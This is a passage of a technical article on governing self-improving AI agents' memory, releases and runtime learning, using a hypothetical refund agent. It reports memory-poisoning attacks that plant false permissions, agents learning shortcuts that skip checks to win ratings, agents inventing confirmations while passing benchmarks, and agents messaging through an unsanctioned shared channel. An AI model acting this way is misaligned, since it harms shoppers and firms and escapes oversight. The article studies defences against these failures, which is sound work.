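| Alignment training | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Self-description | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
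| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weight changes during use | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

These inputs are Tallam's illustrations, not measurements, and Tallam calls the score "not a calibrated benchmark". The ranking depends on these guesses. If weights changed half as often (μ = 0.1), their score would fall to 0.45 and memory would rank first. If an agent's weights never change at runtime, that layer scores zero.

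The formula is more useful for seeing what a control would achieve. If the firm takes regular snapshots that raise the reversibility of memory from 0.35 to 0.9, the score drops from 0.61 to 0.09, even though the agent writes as many notes as before.

The score also has no term for reach, so a note in one shop's memory scores the same as a note that all 200 shops read. It assigns no burden to a fully reversible change, even though deleting a bad note doesn't recover the refunds that the refund agent paid because of it.

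Tallam also recommends reviewing an agent as often as its deepest changeable layer changes. A monthly check of the refund agent's instructions would miss daily changes to its memory. In the paper's small experiment, restoring an agent's self-description didn't fully restore its behaviour, which is another reason to check more than the visible text.

### Sending all lasting change through releases

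The strictest arrangement lets an instance keep notes during a task but discards them at the end. Anything that should last goes through a release. Preferences such as replying in French can still differ between shops, but each shop's owner enters them in a settings form, and the agent can't add to them.

A release then has to include more than the prompt. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessadda-Vial, 2026) versions agents, prompts, models, tools, skills and policies separately. An approved combination becomes an immutable baseline, a fixed record of which versions belong together. The design keeps this governed configuration separate from runtime, which is a single execution of it.

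Quessadda-Vial compared five platforms for running and monitoring such systems: LangSmith, Langfuse, Helicone, Braintrust and PromptLayer. All five keep versions of prompts, but none has a built-in immutable baseline for the whole configuration. A firm that relies on prompt versions alone might know which instructions were in force on a given date, but not which skills and retrieval settings were used with them.

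The design also records which items depend on which. When one changes, the system follows these links and flags whatever the change could affect. If the refund agent gets a new courier-lookup tool, for example, the saved script that calls the old one needs to be tested again. The evaluation covers three agent frameworks and shows that the same governance rules can work across them. It doesn't test whether agents governed this way make fewer mistakes.

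The main advantage of this arrangement is that test results still apply when the agent is in use, because the agent does not change after it passes. Engineers can also reproduce failures, and a bad lesson from one shop is discarded when the task ends. In the experiment by Xiong and colleagues, two of the three agents did better when they added nothing to memory than when they stored every finished task.

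But in the same experiment, the health-records agent got more than twice as many questions right when it added strictly checked cases as when it added none. If a firm holds new cases for a monthly release, its agent may repeat a known mistake for weeks. The firm also needs tests that represent the agent's work, which it may not have.

### Letting the agent learn freely at runtime

At the other extreme, the agent can write lessons at any time and use them in its next task. In *Exo*, Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues (2026) make the case against waiting for a separate improvement process, although their own system keeps some controls.

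In one study of agents in production, 75% of the teams interviewed evaluated their agents without a benchmark set. Even a team with good tests may struggle to use them, because some agent tasks now last days or weeks and every candidate version needs a full run. Tests also go out of date as services and users' needs change. Meanwhile, an agent with a fixed procedure can notice that most of its diagnostic output is useless and still have to read all of it each time.

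This is a serious objection to slow releases, but a lack of tests is a problem for runtime learning too, because an agent can learn from experience only if it can find out which attempts went well. The objection is strongest where live work gives a clear result that was hard to get in advance, such as whether a repaired service is running again.

*MemRL* shows what free learning can achieve when such results exist. Each entry in its memory has three parts: the request, a record of how the agent handled it, and a number Q that estimates how useful the record is. For a new task, the system first finds the stored requests that are most similar. It then ranks them by

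score = (1 − λ) × similarity + λ × Q

after putting both quantities on a common scale. In the tests, λ = 0.5 worked best, so usefulness and similarity counted equally. The agent attempts the task with the top few records in its input and receives a reward *r*. Each record that it used then gets a new value:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate. A language model also summarises the new attempt and adds it to the store, so the memory keeps growing.

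The researchers ran the method on five sets of tasks for ten rounds each. The table shows success rates in the last round.

| Task | Model | No memory | MemRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | GPT-4o | 48.5% | 59.5% |
| Operating-system tasks | GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 78.8% |
| Database tasks | GPT-4o-mini | 86.0% | 96.0% |
| Exploring a simulated home | GPT-5-mini | 77.7% | 94.9% |
| Very hard exam questions | Gemini 3 Pro | 35.7% | 57.0% |
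| Average | | 63.1% | 77.2% |

Ordinary retrieval by similarity averaged 67.9%, so having a memory of past attempts accounts for about 5 of the 14 points gained. MemP, a rival method without learned Q values, averaged 73.6%, so most of the gain is possible without them. The agent was also given the same tasks in every round, so its score in the last round partly measures how well it remembers feedback on them. On the exam questions, a version that could use only feedback from the same question solved 61.0% of them at least once, about the same as the full method's 60.6%.

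A better test of learning froze the memory after training and gave the agent unseen tasks in every area except the exam questions. The average success rate was 79.4%, compared with 70.9% without memory and 76.5% with ordinary retrieval by similarity, so the lessons carried over to new tasks. This method suits a release process, since a firm could let a test agent learn, freeze its memory, check it on unseen tasks and release the frozen copy.

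*MemRL* includes a proof that the Q values settle around the true average reward if the model stays fixed and tasks keep coming from the same distribution. But a shop's requests change with the seasons, so a record that was useful in July may have a misleading score by Christmas. The method also has trouble assigning credit when the agent uses several records at once, because a useless record can gain value from another record's success.

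The choice of reward matters even more. If the refund agent learned from shoppers' ratings, its note about quick refunds might start with Q = 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.3 and a reward of 1 for each top rating, three top ratings would raise Q to 0.73. The system would then retrieve the note more often, and the agent would pay more refunds that the shop never wanted, even though the update was working as designed. Shao and colleagues found the same hazard in their feedback cases, but here the Q update strengthens it.

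### Adopting changes behind an automatic gate

Between these extremes, an agent or a search program can propose changes that take effect once they pass an automatic check. Exo and Mi-Memory both work this way, but they protect very different parts of the system.

Exo lets an agent rewrite almost all of its harness, the software that assembles the model's input and carries out its actions. The agent can change its prompts, tools, memory search and summaries, and its method for deciding what to improve next. A protected layer beneath the harness's editable parts stores credentials, past versions and a complete history of messages, tool calls and changes. New events can be added to the history, but the agent can't alter or delete old ones.

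The agent changes itself by editing its own code in a sandbox, an isolated working area, and asking to activate the new version. A separate program called the guardian checks that version. If it passes, it takes over mid-task with the history intact; otherwise, the old version keeps running.

Krentsel and colleagues tested this on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday requests across nine applications. The agent learned from 50 tasks with feedback, then did 100 new variants without feedback. It passed 96.9% of them, the same rate as an agent that started with identical software but couldn't edit it. The cost per task fell from $0.359 to $0.141. One of the agent's changes was a tool that fetched the documentation for several applications at once instead of looking it up piece by piece.

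The savings depend on repetition. In an online game, Exo trained a character's combat skills for $3.71, compared with $7.26 and $7.95 for two other agents, in one run each. When the goal was to complete the most different quests, Exo cost $0.28 per quest point, more than the other agents' $0.24 and $0.21. It had paid to build tools it rarely used again. A weaker model, GPT-5-mini, made few edits and gained little from them on AppWorld.

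By default, Exo's guardian checks only that the new version builds without errors, not that it runs or works well. A version of the refund agent that paid every request without looking at the order could pass this check. The protected history would show what had happened and let an engineer restore the old version, but it wouldn't recover the money. Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and add that the most permissive development setup enforces none of the protections.

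They suggest stronger guardians that try each change in a copy of the environment, or ask a model to review it or a person to approve it. The Self-Healing Harness, which they cite, already tests new behavioural rules with replays or forward trials before accepting them. With good tests and a person's approval, a guardian would amount to a fast release process.

Mi-Memory starts from a fixed system and opens only selected parts. Its designers lock the code for extraction, storage and retrieval, along with the benchmark and the rules for accepting a change. An automated search may then adjust a declared list of settings, each with a permitted range:

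- the prompts for extracting facts, and the limit on how many facts to keep
- the number of notes to retrieve, and the balance between matching words and matching meaning
- the rules for compressing and pruning old notes
- switches for features such as handling conflicting notes

People control everything else through a separate loop, in which an engineer predicts what a change will fix, makes the change and compares the results question by question. If a problem requires new code or a different test, the automated search has to pass it to that loop.

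The system checks each proposed setting for format, permitted values, novelty, intact prompts and stable results on replay. A further review checks for signs that the search is overusing one kind of change. If accuracy falls more than three percentage points below the best version so far, the system restores that version.

On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, the search raised accuracy from 75.58% to 94.74% (from 1,164 to 1,459 correct answers out of 1,540). *Mi-Memory* presents this as a description of one staged run, without repeated trials. The search used the same benchmark as the final evaluation, so some of the gain may come from fitting its particular questions. The whole process ran offline, and the team hasn't evaluated it on live users.

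The three-point limit also allows 46 more wrong answers on 1,540 questions before the automatic restore begins, and those could all concern one important subject. The human-run loop partly guards against this by requiring that no category of question worsen by more than a set threshold. The refund agent would need the same protection for refunds, because a small fall in average quality could hide a large rise in wrong payments.

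Exo's approach suits work where nobody knows in advance what the agent will need to change, while Mi-Memory's suits a firm that can name a few useful settings and test them well. The refund agent looks closer to the Mi-Memory case. The firm could let an automated search choose whether to retrieve four notes or eight, without letting it change the refund limit.

### Choosing an arrangement

Four conditions should guide the choice.

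| Condition | Favours releases | Favours an automatic gate | Favours free runtime learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from an error | Serious or impossible to undo | Moderate and mostly reversible | Small and easy to correct |
| Instances affected | Many | A few, or one at a time | One |
| Speed of change in the environment | Slower than the release cycle | Too fast for people to approve each change | So fast that lessons expire within a task or a day |
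| Available tests | Good, but slow or in need of human judgement | Good, fast and automatic | Poor in advance, but live work gives reliable results |

A rough calculation shows how these conditions interact. Suppose the refund agent finds a new lesson with a 90% chance of being right. The lesson saves each shop $5 a day if it is right, but if it is wrong it costs each shop $100 a day for the week it takes someone to notice. A release takes two weeks.

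Waiting gives up an expected 0.9 × $5 × 14 = $63 per shop. A perfect test would avoid an expected loss of 0.1 × $100 × 7 = $70. Waiting is therefore better by $7 per shop, or $1,400 across 200 shops, before the cost of the test. The test costs about the same for one shop as for 200, so the case for a release is stronger when a change affects many shops.

Small changes reverse the answer. If the test catches only half of all bad lessons, waiting avoids just $35 and the firm is better off adopting the lesson at once. If a wrong lesson costs $1,000 a day, a perfect test avoids $700 and waiting is clearly better. If the lesson goes out of date within two weeks, the release arrives too late to help.

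A firm can use different arrangements for different rows of its inventory. For the refund agent, one shop's preferred language can change at runtime because a mistake does little harm and the owner will soon notice it. An automatic gate could control changes to the number of notes the agent retrieves, provided the tests include refund decisions. Lessons and skills that affect payments should wait for a release, even if waiting delays some savings.

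## Setting the rules for memory during work

While lessons and skills wait for a release, each shop's instance of the refund agent still needs to remember what happened there and what the owner wants, without turning any of it into a new general rule. The 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed focus more on accumulating and retrieving memory than on governing it. Several designs from 2026 address this gap, though some have not been implemented.

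### The life of one entry

Suppose the refund agent pays a shopper $40 for a lamp that arrived broken, and the shopper replies, "Thanks, that was quick!" The instance then drafts a note: "The customer was pleased by a refund, so offer refunds early." The note should go through most of the steps below before it can affect a later task.

| Step | Choices | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Let the agent save the note, or only nominate it | Unchecked model output becomes lasting memory |
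| Checked | Add, merge, replace an older note, quarantine, reject, or send to the offline loop | New rules, duplicates and contradictions build up |
| Stored | Which details of the source to keep, and who may read the note | The note loses its context or reaches another shop |
| Retrieved | Which requests the note may serve | The note steers a decision that it has no bearing on |
| Revalidated | Trust the stored value or look up the current one | The agent acts on a stale fact |
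| Expired | Archive or delete, and what to do about copies | A deleted note survives in a summary |

In Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?*, a guide to memory for agents in production, the agent can only propose a fact for storage. A separate policy layer checks the fact's source, scope, sensitivity and purpose to determine whether to store it. If the fact isn't stored, the agent can still use it for the rest of the session.

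The check then has to separate the event in the note from the rule. *Jev-Mem* (2026), a memory design, has a model sort observations by type. An event is a particular experience involving someone. A preference is a like, a dislike or a habitual choice that belongs to a known person, and an isolated action doesn't count as one. By this test, "the shopper was pleased by a refund" is an event, and a single thank-you doesn't establish a preference even for that shopper. "Offer refunds early" is neither, because it tells the agent how to treat everyone. The firm can keep the event and send the rule to the offline loop. (Jev-Mem itself stores every valid observation whatever its type, so the firm would have to add the refusal.)

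Next, the system compares the event with what it already holds. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary report from IBM Research, includes quarantine among the options at this step. Quarantine suits notes that the check can't classify, provided the agent can't read them while they wait for review. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), a new fact can replace an older one that it contradicts, but a project's locked rules are held separately. With the same approach, a new returns address could replace the old one in the refund agent's memory, but no note could replace the refund limit.

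The stored entry might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Content | The shopper on order 2217 thanked the shop after a $40 refund for a broken lamp |
| Kind | Event |
| Source | Shopper's message, session 881, 3 May |
| Writer | Shop 14's instance, running release 12 |
| Scope | Shop 14, questions about order 2217 |
| Expiry | 90 days |
| Original | Link to the full conversation |

The link matters because summaries lose details. In the IBM design, the search index holds a short summary of each episode, and the agent can fetch the full original when the summary isn't enough. Preferences need their original context too. If the owner writes "keep it short" about a text message for the spring sale, the entry should record that the request was about that message. The tool-drift experiments showed what can happen when a memory system keeps only a general note such as "the user prefers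 brevity".

*Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that the recording step can also turn a casual, hedged remark into a confident fact, which the agent then acts on. In one test, the agent had a note about whether a user called Alice had administrator clearance. When the note was worded confidently, the agent granted the request 81% of the time, whether or not the note included "a user states". It did so far less often when the wording was hedged. Entries should therefore keep the speaker's "perhaps" or "I think", and naming the source may do little to make the agent careful.

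An agent should look up some facts each time instead of relying on memory. In Microsoft's example, an engineering lead tells an agent that a project will finish on December 15, and the official schedule later moves to November 18. The agent can remember how the lead likes summaries laid out, but it should look up the date. If the lookup fails, it may give the stored date only where policy allows, with its source and time. Bhonsle, Abraham and Govindarajan's *How Agentic Memory Enables Durable, Reliable AI Agents* describes a similar approach at Salesforce, where trusted company records take priority over remarks in conversation. It is the company's account of its own product and gives no test results. The refund agent can rely on its memory of the thank-you, because that event won't change, but it should check the payment system to see whether order 2217 has already been refunded.

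Deleting a memory entry may leave copies in summaries, caches and search indexes. *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to disable these copies without finding them. Every source has a counter that starts at zero, and anything derived from the source records the counter's value. When the owner revokes the source, its counter rises to one. A summary that still carries a zero fails a check the next time the system loads it.

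### Limiting what an entry can justify

A note can be accurate and still carry more weight than its source deserves. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, deal with this by ranking claims according to how much of the agent's conduct they bind:

description < attribute < preference < rule < permission

Each claim has a kind, κ, and an authority, α, which is the strongest kind that its source may establish. The agent can use the claim only at the lower of the two levels:

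λ = min(κ, α)

A web page or an attached document has only the authority of a description. Another party to a conversation can establish only attributes, and only about themselves. If a shopper writes "you should always refund people at once", the claim is a rule, which the shopper cannot establish, so λ is an attribute of that shopper.

Before each retrieval, a model classifies the request by the level it needs. The system then admits only claims that reach that level. For any level above a description, the claims must also cover the right person. The thank-you can be used to answer "How did this shopper's last refund go?", which needs only a description, but not "May I refund this order?", which needs a permission. The system filters claims before ranking them by similarity, so a note can't be admitted just because its wording closely matches the request.

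Li and colleagues tested SAFE-Mem on MPBench, a benchmark in which outside documents plant false preferences, policies and permissions. Across four models, attacks succeeded in 10.9% to 49.8% of cases without a defence and in 1.5% to 6.2% with SAFE-Mem. With SAFE-Mem, the agent also recalled at least 83% of what users had explicitly asked it to keep. A stricter defence, TMA-NM, blocked slightly more attacks on three of the models, but the agent then recalled less than 10% of what users had asked it to keep.

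SAFE-Mem did much worse when a document just suggested something about the user. The agent avoided stating the suggestion as fact in only about half of these cases. SAFE-Mem's labels also depend on language models, which classify both the claim and the request.

The design gives a user's own words the highest authority. That suits a personal assistant, but the refund agent's owner shares authority over it with others, so the firm would have to rank its release above anything the owner types into a chat.

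### Enforcing permissions outside the model

Writing "never save general rules" in the agent's instructions may not stop it from saving one, because the model also reads shoppers' messages and old notes, and any of them may lead it to save a rule anyway. Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues compare the problem to memory protection in an operating system, which checks a program's permissions without judging what the program has written. In *MemLineage* (2026), the program that runs the model holds the keys for signing memory entries, so the model can't produce the owner's signature by writing that the owner approved.

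For the refund agent, the permissions could be:

| Store | Who can read it | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and approved guidance | Every instance | The release process |
| One shop's facts and events | That shop's instance | The memory service, after its check |
| Notes within a task | The instance doing the task | The same instance |
| Proposals for the offline loop | The firm's reviewers | Any instance, which can add but not read |

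If instances could read one another's proposals, that store would become shared memory.

The read-only guidance can still improve an agent's performance. Jayaram and colleagues extracted guidelines from one set of AppWorld tasks and gave them to a GPT-4.1 agent on a separate test set. The share of scenarios in which the agent completed every task rose from 50.0% to 64.3%, which the researchers treat as early evidence of feasibility. Their system also doesn't give the agent tools to merge or edit memories, so that people can see and govern those changes.

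Each shop's notes have to stay separate when the system searches, merges or deletes them, as well as when it stores them. A nightly job that merges similar notes from all 200 shops would create shared memory even if each shop had its own database. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that agents in a July evaluation had exchanged messages through an unsanctioned shared channel. Isolation must therefore cover every place where an agent can write, which for the refund agent might include comments on support tickets and the notes field of an order.

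Memory entries should also carry less authority than the release when the model reads them. The system can place them in a separate block marked as background and tell the agent to follow the release's instructions if an entry conflicts with them. Such warnings helped only partly in tests by Shao et al. and Dabas et al., so the refund tool should enforce the $100 and 30-day limits in its own code.

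ClawMMU would check where the details of an action come from. If an agent tried to pay a bank account that it found in an old invoice, the software would trace the account number to an untrusted document and block the payment until the owner approved it. Anything the model writes, including a summary, would have the lowest authority until the owner raised it. Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues haven't yet built the system. They also point out that the model could still make a bad decision using values that pass every check. For example, it could wrongly refund $60 to the right shopper.

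### SSGM

In *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) propose SSGM (Stability and Safety Governed Memory), a framework that puts a layer of software between the agent and its memory to check what goes in and what comes out. SSGM is a conceptual design, and its central claims are still hypotheses for others to test.

The write check compares a proposed change, ΔM, with a protected set of core facts. If the two contradict each other, the system rejects the change. Otherwise it adds the change to memory:

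new memory = old memory ∪ ΔM

For the refund agent, the core facts would include the $100 limit, so the check would reject "refunds go up to $150". It would accept "offer refunds early", because offering a permitted refund sooner doesn't contradict any limit. A contradiction check therefore can't replace the test for whether a note is a rule.

The read filter begins with the notes most similar to the request. It removes those that the user has no right to see, those without a trusted source and those that have gone unused for too long. An entry's freshness after *t* days without use is

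w = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

where η sets the time scale and κ the shape of the decline. (This κ has nothing to do with the one in SAFE-Mem.) With η = 90, κ = 2 and a threshold of 0.5, an entry drops out after about 75 days. A note about Christmas returns that the agent last used in January would be gone by April, long before the next Christmas. A wrong returns address that the agent retrieves every day would always count as fresh, because each successful retrieval restarts the clock. Freshness of this kind doesn't show whether a fact is still true, so the agent has to revalidate it separately.

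SSGM keeps an editable graph of linked facts, which the agent searches as it works, and a log of the original interactions, which the system can add to but not edit. The system periodically corrects the graph against the log. In the paper's example, repeated summaries turn "I like mild spicy food" into "loves very spicy food". The log still has the original sentence, so the system can restore "mild".

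Lam and colleagues bound how far such errors can grow. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε and the system corrects the graph every N rewrites, the error stays near Nε, however long the agent runs. Without correction, it can reach Tε after T rewrites. With daily rewrites, errors can build up over seven rewrites if the system corrects the graph weekly, compared with 365 over a year without correction. But the proof assumes that each correction leaves only a small error, and a language model making the corrections may add its own mistakes.

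The checks also take time, which could slow the agent's replies. Lam and colleagues suggest accepting some notes at once and cleaning them later in the background. A bad note could affect decisions in the meantime, so the refund agent shouldn't use this shortcut for anything that affects payments.

### MemGuard

In *MemGuard*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) built and tested a system that judges each experience once and uses that judgement for as long as the memory entry exists. After a task, a language model called the verifier reads the record of what the agent did and gives separate scores from 1 to 5 for whether the agent finished the task, whether the evidence supports the result, whether the actions were valid and whether the lesson would apply elsewhere. The system converts each score *s* to (s − 1)/4 and averages the four to get a reward between 0 and 1. An entry becomes active only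 if its reward is at least 0.70 and the verifier's confidence is at least 0.60.

In one example, a web agent filtered a table of users, edited the first row and saved the change without checking that it had the right person. The verifier gave scores of 3, 3, 3 and 2, which average about 0.44 after conversion. The system provisionally stored a warning to check the row's identity before editing, instead of saving "edit the first row" as a method.

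The reward, confidence, verdict and time of the check stay attached to the entry. When the agent searches its memory, weak or disputed entries rank lower. The same data help the system settle conflicts between entries and decide which to summarise or archive.

Wang and colleagues compared MemGuard with other methods on four benchmarks and four models. One control used the verifier's verdict only to decide what to store. The table shows success rates on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. ReasoningBank is an earlier method that stores strategies from past attempts.

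| Model | No memory | ReasoningBank | Verifier at entry only | MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-Flash | 32.8% | 38.6% | 42.6% | 44.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus | 44.2% | 50.5% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 39.4% | 45.4% | 49.6% | 50.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 56.4% | 63.1% | 67.8% | 69.1% |

MemGuard had the best average in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Its lead over the entry-only control ranged from 1.1 to 6.4 percentage points and averaged about 2.5. So keeping the verdict helps, but on WebArena the entry check alone produced most of the improvement over having no memory. All methods had the same task order and limits on steps and retrieval, and none could see the benchmark's hidden answers when deciding what to store. MemGuard used about 1,000 to 2,500 more tokens per task than an agent without memory.

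The researchers also checked 800 of the verifier's decisions by hand and found that it had wrongly accepted 60 experiences. Later checks stopped 38 of them from becoming active. The agent retrieved 18 of the other 22; 12 influenced an action, and 6 were linked to a failed task. When the researchers corrupted 30% of the verifier's labels at random, MemGuard lost 0.3 to 2.6 fewer points than the entry-only control. A verifier that makes the same mistake every time could do more harm than these random errors.

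MemGuard's entries are mostly lessons about how to do a task, and its fourth score is higher for lessons that apply widely. That makes sense for an agent that should improve as it works, but it would let the refund agent learn general rules that the firm wants to test first. The firm could still use the method by attaching the evidence for each event to the entry at runtime and sending high-scoring lessons to the offline loop as proposals. Wang and colleagues haven't tested MemGuard where mistakes have financial or legal consequences.

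### When facts act as rules

Even if the check works perfectly and the instance stores only events, after a month it could hold 50 true notes about shoppers who were pleased with quick refunds. Loading several of them while the agent is deciding on a refund may push it towards paying, just as "offer refunds early" would. Each note is accurate, but the selection is misleading because shoppers who politely accepted a refusal may have left no note.

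One remedy is to limit which facts the system can use for each decision. For a refund, it could load the order, the payment record and the courier's report, but no notes about how pleased anyone was. This may leave out something relevant from an earlier conversation, such as a shopper's report that the replacement lamp also arrived broken. The firm could allow notes about the same order and exclude those about other shoppers.

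Owners' requests are difficult in another way. "Ask me before refunding gift cards" is a rule, but it covers one shop and makes the agent more cautious. "Refund up to $300 without asking me" gives the agent more power. A reasonable policy would accept the first at runtime and require the owner to use an approved setting for the second, if the release offers one. But even a restriction can do harm, since an owner who writes "never refund anyone" may be asking the agent to deny shoppers refunds they are legally entitled to.

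The check will also make mistakes. Suppose the 200 instances propose 2,000 notes a day and 40 of these are really rules. A check that catches 90% of rules lets through four a day, or about 120 a month. If it also mistakes 5% of the other notes for rules, it holds back 98 useful facts a day. A stricter check would let through fewer rules but hold back more facts. The firm could use a strict check for notes that mention refunds and a looser one for notes on matters such as the language of replies. It could also recheck stored notes periodically, because a rule that gets past the check will otherwise stay in memory until it expires.

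## Turning run records into a proposed change

When the memory check rejects a rule such as "offer refunds early", the firm can treat it as a suggestion for the offline loop. The firm also has the run records, full logs of what each instance read, did and wrote. Someone still has to work out what keeps going wrong and write a candidate change specific enough to test.

IBM has built software that does part of this work. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) reports mostly on what went wrong with it. The software extracts one to three short lessons from each run and merges near-duplicates into guidelines. The agent then receives either all the guidelines or a selection.

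### Freezing and cleaning the records

The firm first saves a fixed snapshot, because the 200 instances keep writing while an engineer looks for the cause of a failure. The snapshot has to include the notes the model read in each run, because the system may have rewritten them since. In *Self-improving agents*, a guide from Arize, which sells monitoring software for agents, Kargwal also recommends keeping the earlier version with every proposed change, so that a team can later match each result to the version that produced it.

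Some run records provide no evidence about the agent's judgement. In one of IBM's tests, a model rejected a setting in every request, and the surrounding software hid the error. Every task failed, yet the log looked plausible. Lessons drawn from those runs would have wrongly attributed a connection fault to the agent.

Each remaining run needs a label for how it ended. IBM takes the label from the benchmark's evaluator and never from the model's own report. The refund agent has no such evaluator, but the payment system and the courier's records can show the outcome in many cases.

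The order of the records can matter too. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) re-tested two methods that build memory from past runs, using three repeats and shuffled task orders. According to Kargwal, ReasoningBank raised the average success rate on WebArena by 1.5 points in the usual order but lowered it by 4.5 points when the tasks were shuffled. If software reads the snapshot one record at a time, the firm could run the software on several shuffled copies and keep the lessons that come up every time.

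The firm should remove personal data from run records before anyone extracts lessons from them. *MemEvoBench* describes agents that found phone numbers and salaries in memory and forwarded them as ordinary context. *State & Memory Management*, a wiki page on agent design, recommends filtering such data before it reaches any long-term store and indexing records by user, so that the firm can delete one person's data on request. For the refund agent, a filter could replace a name and address with "shopper A" but keep the $60 and the 34 days. If it also masked the dates, nobody could check the case against the 30-day rule. When someone requests deletion, the firm has to delete their data from the frozen snapshot as well, even though this makes the original analysis harder to repeat.

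### Finding a failure that recurs

An agent may fail a task once by chance. When IBM repeated identical runs of DeepSeek-V3.2, about 32 of 168 tasks switched between pass and fail, while the total score barely changed. A team that wrote a rule for each failed task would often be writing rules for problems that don't exist.

*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) shows that a large set of complaints may reveal little about what to fix. Users of NVInfo, a question-answering bot at NVIDIA, had left 495 negative ratings. The researchers traced 26 to routing errors, such as sending a question about vacation days in Canada to the part of the system that handles public holidays. They estimated that about 16 more came from badly reworded questions. This gave the team two definite problems to fix, but fixing both completely would have dealt with fewer than one complaint in ten.

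The visible error may come long after its cause. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that fails at step 15 because of a decision at step 3. One way to make the diagnosis checkable is to require the model that proposes lessons to list the agent's key decisions too, as *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) does. For a successful run, the model must also cite what happened next as evidence that each decision was necessary. A reviewer can then compare the claim with the log.

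### How successful runs spread shortcuts

Agent Workflow Memory, the other method in the fragility study, learns only from successful runs, which it summarises into reusable procedures. This also selects for whatever made those runs succeed, including the shortcuts that Shao and colleagues saw agents learn from good ratings.

Suppose the refund agent handled 1,000 claims for damaged goods last month and didn't check the courier's report in 300 of them. Shoppers gave a top rating to 60% of the claims where it checked the report and 90% of those where it didn't, because the money came sooner. If the firm keeps only the top-rated runs, it has 420 with the check and 270 without. The share of runs without the check has risen from 30% to 39%, although the agent hasn't changed yet.

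In general, let *p* be the share of runs that contain a shortcut, *s* the chance that such a run counts as a success, and *h* the same chance for an honest run. After selection, the share is

p′ = ps / (ps + (1 − p)h)

The odds of finding the shortcut grow by a factor of s/h, which is 1.5 here. If the agent then copied the selected mix, 49% of the runs selected the next month would contain the shortcut.

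Replacing ratings with task completion may not solve this. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) re-examined runs that had passed τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and found that 27% to 78% of the successes involved a breach of procedure or a failure to inform or serve the user properly. An agent can bypass authorisation or invent a confirmation and still get full marks on a benchmark that scores only the outcome.

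A filter for malicious text won't help either, because memory can cause problems without containing any. *The Memory Trap* (2026) found that memory from entirely benign interactions could lead frontier agents to act on high-stakes tasks without checking.

The firm can reduce the problem by scoring the agent's procedure separately from the outcome. For damage claims, the tool log shows whether the agent opened the courier's report, whatever the shopper thought of the service. Failed runs belong in the snapshot too. IBM kept them, and 62 of the 290 lessons extracted for DeepSeek-V3.2 came from those runs.

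### Writing the smallest change

For the 300 skipped checks, the smallest change to propose might be one new line in the instructions: "Open the courier's report before paying a damage claim." If the firm adds only that line, it can attribute a difference in the test results to the new line, which it couldn't do if it rewrote the refund instructions at the same time.

A small change can be wrong even when many runs produce it. Many IBM runs independently produced the lesson that, to read a long list from an application, the agent should keep requesting pages until one holds fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the application's default was 5, so the agent received five items on the first page and concluded that it had reached the end. IBM's engineers reworded the guideline by hand so that the agent sets the limit itself and continues until a page comes back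 empty.

The affected task recovered. The success rate on the hardest tasks also rose from 66.7% to 73.0%, a gain of about four tasks, but Jayaram and colleagues treat differences of fewer than about five as noise. They conclude that the number of runs behind a lesson measures how often it comes up, not whether it is correct.

The number of lessons merged into each guideline is still useful for deciding which guidelines to show the agent, if the software keeps it. An early version of IBM's merging step dropped this count without warning. The step now checks that the counts on the merged guidelines add up to the original number of lessons.

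A firm that discards every one-off lesson may lose most of the benefit. IBM first asked a model to condense the lessons into a few highly relevant rules. It produced 12, which read well and raised DeepSeek's success rate by 2.9 points. The fuller set of 191 guidelines raised it by 9.5 points, and 144 of those guidelines came from a single lesson each. A firm can hardly test 191 changes one by one, but it could release the rare lessons as a batch of reference notes for similar tasks, and require a confirmed, recurring cause for any change that affects payments.

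The batch of guidelines would also have to suit the model. The weaker gpt-oss-120b succeeded on 39.9% of tasks without guidelines, 51.2% with all 199 of its own, and 55.4% with a selection of about 29. A firm that changes the agent's model should therefore reconsider its guidelines too.

The same fix can take several forms:

| Form | Possible fix for the skipped check | Ease of inspection | Ease of reversal |
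|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Open the courier's report before paying a damage claim" | High: one line to read | High: restore the old line |
| Skill | The refund script fetches the report and stops if there is none | Fairly high: readable code, though someone has to run it | High, unless other scripts depend on it |
| Retrieval setting | Always load the returns rules for damage claims | Low: the setting is readable, but its effect on the model's input varies by task | High if the firm keeps the old index and settings |
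| Shared memory entry | "Claims for glassware often lack a courier's report on the first day" | High for one entry, low among thousands | Medium: delete the entry and everything derived from it |
| Weights | Further training on the 700 correctly handled claims | Very low: no readable difference | Medium: restore the old weights, which also undoes everything else in that training |

Kargwal likewise considers prompts and skills usually easy to inspect and undo, and model weights less transparent and harder to reverse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) ranks by risk instead, rating an agent that edits its own system prompt as high risk and one that writes new skills as medium risk. Both rankings can be right, because a prompt line that takes seconds to remove may affect every task until someone removes it.

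The firm can often choose what form the change takes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, points out that an agent can store a skill as a tool, an instruction, a memory entry, control logic or weights. The script looks best for the courier check because an engineer can read it and it works even when the model fails to follow an instruction.

### LinkedIn's customer-support agent

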